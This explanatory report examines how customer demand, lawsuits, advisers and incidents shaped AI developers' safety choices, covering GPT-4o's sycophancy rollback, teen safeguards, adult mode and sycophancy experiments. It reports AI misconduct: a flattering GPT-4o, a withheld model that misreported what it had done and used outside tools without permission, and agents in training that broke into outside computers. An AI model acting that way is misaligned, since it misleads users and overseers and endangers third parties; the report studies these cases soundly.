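After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems, deception and invented facts as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this use would become a larger part of its safety work. Customers had changed the company's priorities by using the product in a way its tests did not cover.

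Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI kept these promises, since a launch the company blocks may leave no public trace. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

OpenAI says GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The article also mentions independent research that found later models safer than GPT-4o.

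One of OpenAI's planned fixes was to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should catch praise that people tire of after a week. It would be less useful for someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot and stays happy with it, because long-term satisfaction still measures what users like.

### Protests and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI restored the model only for paying customers, and Altman said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

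OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers said they wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

Of all the decisions about GPT-4o, the decision to restore it is the easiest to attribute to customers. OpenAI quickly changed its mind after they objected and gave their objections as the reason, even though its concern for vulnerable users was a reason to leave the model off. GPT-5 remained the default, so OpenAI could satisfy its most insistent customers without changing what everyone else used.

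Many of the protesters would deny that what they wanted was bad for them. In a statement, #keep4o, a movement of GPT-4o users, disputes that the model was excessively flattering and says people relied on it for professional and creative work and for "clinical stability". A researcher at Syracuse University found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of the movement's posts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. One man told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. In October 2025 Altman acknowledged that some users loved the model and that it had caused others "harm that they really didn't want".

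### "Code Orange" and the pressure to grow

That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in the message to staff that linked to the goal of 5% more daily users. A team could meet that goal without making ChatGPT more flattering, for example by making it faster or more accurate. But HH had also done well on daily use, so a team under pressure to increase it would have had a reason to bring back some of what made HH popular.

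The pressure increased in December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" in a memo and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects, including advertising. According to the Wall Street Journal, the memo also referred to user signals of the kind that had helped train GPT-4o. OpenAI was looking again to user feedback, which it had partly blamed for a failure about seven months earlier. This did not have to lead to the same failure, because the company had by then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch.

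OpenAI says that the feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" its next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and in January 2026 it made the default personality of one version of GPT-5.2 more conversational, according to its release notes. Even so, Digital Trends reports that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. It seems a developer can give users some of the warmth they want without all of the flattery.

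### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now offered what users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That figure understates demand because only subscribers could choose the model. If about one user in twelve paid, as in late 2026, the share among subscribers would have been a little over 1%. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the model's daily users at about 100,000, while The Decoder said the number could be several times that.

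Low demand may not have been the only reason OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's harmful effects hard to contain and wanted to move users to safer models, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A growing number of lawsuits against OpenAI may also have prompted the retirement, though a California judge's decision to combine 13 of them can't have, because it came after the retirement was announced.

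OpenAI continued to offer GPT-4o to deployers through its application programming interface (API). A companion app could still have used the model, which suggests that safety was not the whole explanation either. But OpenAI may have considered API access less risky, because many deployers use it for work unrelated to companionship.

The retirement also shows that customers' influence had limits. In October, Altman had promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about its removal, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Compared with August, the company had better replacements, fewer people used the old model, and it faced more lawsuits. The public record doesn't show which of these mattered most.

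### What the lawsuits have added

Later lawsuits have added little about the April update. Florida's June 2026 complaint against OpenAI quotes the company's statement, published more than a year earlier, that GPT-4o had become overly supportive, PPC Land reports. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private complaint from the same month, quotes the same statement.

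The new allegations mostly concern the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida alleges that OpenAI launched early to beat Google by a day, cut months of safety testing to one week, and ignored safety staff who wanted more time. If true, this would be good evidence that competition weakened safety testing in 2024, but it wouldn't explain why OpenAI released HH the following year. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, separately alleges that OpenAI weakened its self-harm safeguards to increase engagement.

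In October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI. They allege that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage users to trust it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true.

Better evidence may still emerge. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Internal messages could show whether staff warned about sycophancy before the launch, who made the decision, and how much daily use influenced it.

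### How far customers were responsible

Users' ratings helped make a version of GPT-4o flattering, and its good results with users in A/B tests persuaded OpenAI to release it. Complaints from other users then led OpenAI to withdraw it. These three groups of users may have had few people in common, so it is misleading to treat them as a single customer who wanted one thing.

OpenAI gave the good A/B results as its reason for launching HH, so it probably would not have launched the model without them. In that sense customers shaped the decision. But OpenAI chose to use their ratings as a training signal, and nobody who clicked thumbs-up was asking for a model that flattered everyone. A sycophancy test that could block a launch might have stopped HH even with the same user ratings.

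Ratings were probably not the only technical cause. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI also found that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse.

Georgetown Law points to OpenAI's cuts to safety staff and testing time over the previous year as another possible cause. These cuts could help explain why the company had no launch test for sycophancy. But one of the teams it had dissolved worked on controlling AI smarter than humans, so keeping that team would not necessarily have produced such a test. Expert testers did notice something wrong with HH, and having more of them might not have changed the outcome if the company still trusted its A/B results more than the testers.

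Customer pressure explains the rollback better than it explains GPT-5's safer behaviour. OpenAI withdrew HH within days of the first complaints, before the Raine family sued, although embarrassment and a clear breach of the Model Spec must also have contributed. The work that led to GPT-5 had more varied causes, including troubling emails from users, OpenAI's study with MIT, and concern among staff. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, presented his team's work on vulnerable users, and colleagues then told him about difficult experiences their friends and relatives had had.

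One company's experience can't show how often this happens. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, before it sold a chatbot to the public, so complaints from its own chatbot customers can't have prompted the test. This suggests a developer's research interests can make sycophancy a concern well before customers do. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say how Anthropic used its test, including whether a poor result could block a launch.

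Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a problem across the industry and that fixing it fully would require substantial changes to how developers train models. The Decoder reported that researchers considered GPT-4o especially prone to it. Other developers may therefore have faced similar choices between what users liked and what was good for them. None of them appears to have published a comparable account of its reward signals, A/B results and reasons for launching a model, so it is hard to know whether they avoided putting user approval first or released models that flattered users more mildly and drew few complaints.

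## Safety decisions made under pressure from courts, advisers and incidents

OpenAI has said it launched the April 2025 update because of good results with users. Developers have explained most of their other safety decisions in less detail, and in several cases users wanted the opposite of what the developer did. Courts, advisers, investors and staff were pressing developers in the same months, and some of the developers' AI systems had attacked outside computers. Customer demand is therefore one of several possible explanations for these decisions.

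### Two deaths and the safeguards that followed

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after falling in love with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother sued, alleging that the chatbot had prompted him to do it. Character.AI later stopped teenagers from having open-ended chats and settled the suit, according to *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

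Open-ended chat was the main thing Character.AI offered, so the company gave up much of its appeal to teenagers when it banned them from using it. Teenagers' preferences can't explain the ban, because their use of the feature showed that they wanted it. Their parents' preferences might, since a parent can delete an app or refuse to pay for it, but the lawsuit is the simpler explanation. Settling doesn't prove that the company thought it would lose, because a trial can cost more than a settlement even for a defendant that expects to win.

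Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of the chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can block ChatGPT at certain hours and receive an alert in some high-risk situations. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages so it could apply restrictions to those who seemed to be under 18.

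The Raine suit probably affected the timing of the parental controls, which came soon after it. It may have affected their design less, because OpenAI's safety staff had been discussing vulnerable users since at least June and a system of linked accounts takes time to build. New state laws on companion chatbots also gave the company a reason to act. And parental controls can attract parents, so OpenAI could have been responding to the lawsuit and pleasing customers at the same time.

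The Raine case has not reached trial. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped it with other California suits and halted them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). MLex counted 12 cases, but some later reports count 13. By October, another four suits were expected to join them, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

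Most of the early cases involved adults. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that the request to group them described eight cases, five concerning deaths and only two concerning minors. Lawsuits alone therefore don't explain why so many of OpenAI's most visible new safeguards were for teenagers. A likely reason is that restricting minors puts less revenue at risk. Adults pay for most subscriptions and complain when a chatbot treats them as children, whereas few people will argue that a 14-year-old should have an unrestricted chatbot.

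### Adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversation for adults, citing the need to "treat adult users like adults". He has suggested that explicit content would probably increase growth and revenue.

OpenAI knew there was demand for erotica. In early 2021, executives noticed that much of the traffic from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used OpenAI's technology, was sexual. The game sometimes steered players into violent sexual scenes they hadn't asked for. OpenAI removed the game from its platform and banned erotica later that year. "We didn't want to be just an erotica company," one former employee told the Wall Street Journal. Staff also worried that erotica would crowd out other uses of the technology.

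The argument resumed in 2024, when some employees and executives proposed pornographic products. Colleagues replied that OpenAI was already struggling to protect users' mental health, and the company did not pursue the proposals. So for about four years, OpenAI turned down something that many users wanted, starting well before the Raines sued.

In January 2026, OpenAI's handpicked council of advisers on well-being met company representatives and unanimously opposed adult mode, according to people familiar with the meeting. The advisers warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access the feature. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council that it would still go ahead with the feature.

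In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode, which it had planned for the first quarter. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and improving its personality. People familiar with the decision told the Wall Street Journal that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed.

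Later that month, OpenAI put adult mode on hold indefinitely, which is its latest reported status. The company told the Financial Times that it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment first. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that staff questioned whether the project fitted OpenAI's mission, and that investors thought the risk was too great for the likely return. Some people at the company had discussed dropping it entirely.

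OpenAI heard the advisers' objections in January and carried on, so the objections were not enough by themselves. Investors may have made more difference. They worried about the risks described in Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) and saw only a small benefit to the business. Customer demand matters here indirectly, because the same investors might have accepted the risk if erotica had promised to double OpenAI's revenue.

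Legal risk was also growing. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google liable for a young woman's depression and suicidal thoughts, and a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about its products' safety for young people. Those cases were about social media, and none of the reports on adult mode gives them as a reason for the hold, but they make the investors' caution easier to understand.

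### Why age estimates put customers in conflict

Adult mode depended on telling adults from minors. OpenAI's system at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have given as many as 12 million of them access. OpenAI said its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

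A developer can identify more minors by treating every doubtful case as a minor, but this also restricts more adults, who make up most of its paying customers. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the share of minors mistaken for adults from 12% to 4% and raises the share of adults mistaken for minors from 1% to 3%. With 100 million minors and 900 million adults, 8 million more minors would get the protections, and 18 million more adults would lose features they are entitled to.

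Adults have complained that ChatGPT identified them as teenagers, Tom's Guide reports. To appeal, they must prove their age by giving another company identity documents or a photograph. Their complaints give OpenAI a commercial reason to choose a looser setting for its age checks. Minors misidentified as adults have no reason to complain, since they get the version they wanted.

### ChatGPT for Teens

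OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features within ordinary ChatGPT, on August 18, 2026. The company turns it on for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. The restrictions cover subjects such as self-harm and sexual roleplay. A study mode offers hints instead of answers, and parents with linked accounts can now get alerts about eating disorders as well as suicide and self-harm. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not encourage teenagers to depend on it emotionally or imply that it has feelings.

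OpenAI presented ChatGPT for Teens mainly as a learning aid, but it also had legal and financial reasons to launch the product. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for Teens with stronger guardrails, parental controls* (2026) reports that several families had sued over harm to children and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The year before, a watchdog group had found that ChatGPT would give researchers posing as vulnerable 13-year-olds detailed plans for drug use and self-injury, according to Ortutay's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026).

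Oregon's attorney general describes the launch differently, alleging in a lawsuit filed in November that OpenAI responded to reports of danger by pressing "further into the youth market", according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate. Huge numbers of teenagers were already using ChatGPT, and a version that reassures parents and schools could make those teenagers safer and keep them as customers.

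The safeguards take staff time at OpenAI. Full-time employees review flagged messages before the company alerts a parent, its head of youth and families told Engadget (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). But OpenAI gave up much less than Character.AI did, because it kept its teenage users.

### How well the teen version worked

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT before and after the launch. On October 7, 2026, its Youth AI Safety Institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, even though the institute gets some of its money from the OpenAI Foundation.

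The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the tests, in which staff ran about 2,000 prompts between July 13 and August 17 and about 2,000 more between August 25 and September 28, mostly from accounts that gave teenage ages. The prompts included 390 different ones about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional, or a general medical service. The table shows how often ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts met each standard on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

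| What the answer did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts, which could be chance, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days. The 10-point fall in answers that named a hotline is harder to attribute to chance, especially as the share for depression fell from 63% to 3%. Other results improved after the launch. For example, the share of answers about drug and alcohol use that named a hotline rose from 4% to 58%. Expert reviewers also thought much of the advice was sound and some of it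 was better than before.

The comparison can't show that the teen settings caused any of these changes, because OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between the two rounds. The institute acknowledges this. It also didn't calculate how often its reviewers agreed with one another.

It can be hard to tell a safety feature from one that keeps people talking. Before the launch, 28% of answers to the crisis prompts ended with a question, often a check on whether the user was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 2% did. A closing question also invites another message, so OpenAI may have cut such questions to make ChatGPT less engaging and removed useful safety checks in the process. Yet the chatbot still offered to continue the conversation in other ways.

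### The dispute over parental alerts

To test the alerts, staff created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent account, and held conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. No parent account received an alert. In the longer mental-health tests, two accounts that had been used for weeks produced a total of four alerts, two before the launch and two after it. Before the launch, one alert arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other arrived three days after it. After the launch, both arrived within an hour of testing on the subject.

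The institute concluded that alerts seemed to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message was. OpenAI disputed this in a statement to Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026), saying that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told the institute that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and later added this to its help pages.

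The institute found that some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, so OpenAI's explanation can explain some of the missing alerts but not all of them. The institute hasn't said how many accounts were in each group, so it's unclear how much of its result still holds. OpenAI also told Engadget that a technical problem might have delayed some messages. Whatever the cause, a parent who linked accounts because of an emergency that afternoon might have expected protection that wasn't there.

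The delay in activating alerts didn't affect the crisis-resource results, since ChatGPT can name a hotline whether or not a parent has linked an account. It also doesn't explain why none of the adult accounts was moved to the teen version when testers talked about middle school and said they were 13. The testers used several such accounts and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days.

### Parents and teenagers as different customers

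The study features show more directly whom OpenAI was trying to please. A parent can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in study mode, but the teenager can leave that mode by deleting a short tag from a message. ChatGPT for Teens also often showed a button labelled "Show me the answer". When testers asked for homework help with study mode off, the chatbot usually suggested using it, but it completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% of them before the launch.

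OpenAI says that the button gives teenagers agency over how they learn. That is a reasonable aim for a 17-year-old, who will soon have to manage without parental controls. But the button also lets teenagers bypass the parental setting. A developer that wants to keep both parents and teenagers as customers has a reason to build products like this, because parents can forbid ChatGPT and teenagers can switch to another chatbot that simply does their homework.

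ChatGPT also continued to collect some product feedback during the tests. In the middle of a conversation about hearing voices and not sleeping for four days, it displayed two responses for the tester to choose between as feedback on a new version. An hour into another conversation, about disordered eating, it displayed a request for an App Store rating. These requests may have appeared by accident, but a teenager in crisis is a poor judge of which response is better, and her choice could influence how the model treats others.

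On October 14, a week after the rating appeared, eight states sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded safety claims. Oregon sued on November 17 for at least $2.035 billion and cited the institute's crisis-resource results. These suits came too late to explain the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, but the earlier private suits and Florida's suit in June could have contributed to it.

Legal pressure of this kind overlaps somewhat with customer pressure. The states rely largely on consumer-protection law, which lets them act when a company misleads its customers. If a parent chose ChatGPT because OpenAI promised alerts, the promise both attracted a customer and created a legal risk. But lawsuits are slow, and the juries that ruled against Meta and Google in March 2026 were judging products that young people had been using for years.

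### A withheld model

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of safety test (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission, even using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

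OpenAI gave up whatever revenue the new model would have earned and risked letting its rivals get ahead. The loss is hard to estimate because customers could keep using the previous model, and OpenAI said it would focus on safer and more capable future models.

Zeff reports that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. No customer had used the model yet, so complaints can't have been the cause. The decision also suggests that OpenAI's test results had gained some influence over launches since the April 2025 update. After that update, the company promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and deception was one of the reasons it blocked this one, though one case doesn't show that the company always keeps its promise.

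Customers may still have been the reason OpenAI cared about the test results. Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to tidy its customer list. The agent uploads everyone's addresses to an outside service without asking, then reports that it only corrected some spelling. The shop may be fined, and its own customers may leave. Both of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults could harm a business buyer in this way, so even a developer that cared only about sales would have had good reason to hold the model back.

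The same faults could also hurt third parties if an agent used its freedom to get into their computers. Concern for customers and concern for third parties explain OpenAI's decision about equally well. A decision about a model that endangered only third parties would be a better test.

### Training pauses and restricted cyber tools

Developers also slowed work that customers never see. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It paused more training in September. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had suspended for several weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. These steps came after AI agents being tested or trained that summer got past their limits and broke into or probed outside computer systems.

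The incidents explain these pauses better than customer demand does, because the pauses came soon after the incidents and dealt directly with how the agents had misbehaved. Customers wanted better models quickly, so the pauses set both companies back, although neither has said by how much. A two-week pause may do little harm if staff can use the time for other work, but it could do a great deal if it makes the company miss a release that rivals are about to match.

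Concern for their reputation with business buyers may still have motivated OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. A bank that reads about an AI agent breaking into another company may wonder what that agent would do on the bank's network. Announcing the pauses publicly could reassure such a bank, but it could also reassure regulators, investors and staff. Eight states used OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack in their October suits, and Iowa brought a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents. Those suits came after the pauses, but OpenAI could have seen that legal trouble was likely.

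Restrictions on cybersecurity tools hurt customers more directly. OpenAI gives only approved users its strongest cyber functions, and the version of its flagship model that it sells to everyone refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Customers without approval, including honest security professionals who want to test their own systems, lose functions they might have paid for. Friar had named cybersecurity products as one source of OpenAI's growth in business sales, so the restriction affects a market the company cares about.

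Selling to approved users lets OpenAI keep part of that market. It may also make the product more attractive to companies that want to defend themselves, since an attack tool is less useful to defenders if anyone can buy it. But most of the people the restriction protects will never know it, and many are not customers. OpenAI's own convictions and its fear of liability and government action explain the restriction more easily than sales do.

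### Weaker promises to stop

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its written pledge to stop developing or releasing more capable models if the dangers grew faster than the safeguards. Under its new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, the news site Semafor reported.

As in models of the AI race, the reasoning is that if one developer stops and the others don't, a less careful company may release the same dangerous model a little later. The argument is serious, but it would excuse almost any developer that is not clearly ahead, and it weakens the promise most when competition is intense.

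In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action on catastrophic AI risk, published its latest safety grades for nine developers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, its reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still received the highest grade, a C+.

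The seven reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents and news reports, and five of the nine companies also answered a survey. Several reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI, so a different panel might have given higher grades. Opinion matters much less in determining whether a company has removed a sentence from its policy. Axios quotes no explanation from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade, objected that the index penalizes companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

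There is no sign that customers asked for these changes, or that many left because of them. Anthropic's existing customers later spent far more, so they don't seem to have stayed because of the pledge. Many probably never knew about it, and others may have regretted its loss, but not enough to change suppliers.

Customers may have contributed to the change without having any opinion about it. Most of the large companies that Wang, Kahl and Xu surveyed already tested or used several families of models, so they could move work to a rival if one developer stopped improving its models. A developer that fears losing customers this way has a reason not to promise to pause alone, even if all of them would prefer the whole industry to slow down.

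Companies that weaken their safety pledges don't always act less cautiously. After dropping its promise, Anthropic suspended some training environments and, by its own account, delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra two months after reviewers criticized the company for weakening its commitments. But neither company is still obliged to act the same way next time, when the commercial cost might be higher.

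Lawsuits could make developers reluctant to restore such obligations. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states suing OpenAI now cite, among other safety claims, its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. The states sued after the four developers had weakened their pause commitments, so the suits can't explain that change. But a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a vague promise is safer to publish than a precise one, which would leave customers and others with less to hold the company to.

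## What lay users prefer: experiments and surveys

The history of GPT-4o shows what users rewarded in one product, but not what they would have chosen if OpenAI had offered alternatives. Experiments can show what users would choose, because researchers decide which chatbot each person gets. The results suggest that a developer that followed its users' ratings would refuse requests less bluntly and keep about as much flattery as chatbots already have. Less blunt refusals could make a product safer for its users, but the flattery is a known problem.

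### How flattery affects people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post, the forum's readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven leading AI models still endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

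The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized their actions. The 2025 preprint covered two of the experiments, with 1,604 people, and reported the same pattern.

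After the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot felt more in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were roughly twice as large for imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

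Participants nonetheless preferred the agreeable replies. They rated the replies' quality 9% to 15% higher, trusted the chatbot more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues concluded that market forces alone were unlikely to solve the problem.

Participants reported these intentions just after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologized or went back to the chatbot. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct.

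A bigger limitation is that the alternative to flattery was disapproval. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because the team found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants may therefore have been avoiding criticism more than seeking praise.

### What people choose when they have other options

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, a neutral one that laid out several perspectives, and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

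A developer that tuned one chatbot to please the majority would therefore disappoint a large minority. Letting people choose a style would suit more of them, but those who most need a second opinion could then choose not to get one.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people on interpersonal conflicts. After one conversation, those who had used the agreeable chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from criticism making people reconsider, rather than flattery making them stubborn. The two teams asked different questions, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

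Commercial chatbots already flatter people to some extent, so developers need to know whether users want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,510 American adults, who each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger. Participants made some decisions without a chatbot, some with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, and others with the same chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards.

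The ordinary chatbot was already one-sided, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's initial leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77%. On five-point scales, users rated this more flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though this could be chance. These differences are too small to matter much to a company, but they are good evidence against strong demand for more flattery.

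Flattery did have a downside. The ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's choices vary) and made their answers more accurate on problems with a correct solution. The more flattering version had almost no average effect on their leanings. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected even the ordinary chatbot to push people further in the direction they already favoured.

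The conversations lasted at most four minutes, and most people have less pride at stake in an investment exercise than in a family quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery might do more harm when the subject touches on someone's identity.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made a chatbot less flattering than usual by telling it to put accuracy before agreement. They compared it with an unchanged version and two others told to be mildly or strongly flattering. In a test where a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time, the unchanged version 60%, and the strongly flattering version 9%.

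They then had 200 people discuss political topics with one of the four versions, and 198 others use one for feedback on their emails. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They didn't rate either flattering version significantly higher than the unchanged one. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest difference. The final emails were of similar quality whichever version people used.

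| Study | Participants | Chatbots compared | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 | Endorsing or critical | The endorsing one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 500 | Agreeable, neutral or challenging | The agreeable one, chosen by 54.6% |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 | Ordinary or more flattering | The ordinary one, very slightly |
| Naveed and Fain | 398 | Accuracy-first, ordinary or flattering | Any of the others over the accuracy-first one |

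These results fit together if people like agreement up to a point and today's chatbots are already close to that point. A developer would then gain nothing by adding flattery but would lose some approval by removing it. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies. All of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, with no clear trend since 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have matched their models to users' tastes. If so, customers would have shaped a safety decision without being asked, but similar training data and methods could also explain why the models are alike.

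### How a small preference can grow in training

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed data that Anthropic had collected for training, in which people chose the more helpful of two answers. They estimated how well each of 23 features of the answers predicted people's choices. All else being equal, people tended to choose the answer that matched the user's beliefs. The people choosing were crowdworkers, though, and paying customers might choose differently.

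Training can turn even a weak preference of this kind into a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this effect in an idealized form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between answers.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a candid one with probability *p*. If the reward signal captures that preference perfectly and training then finds the best trade-off between reward and staying close to the original model, the odds of a flattering answer change like this:

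new odds = old odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

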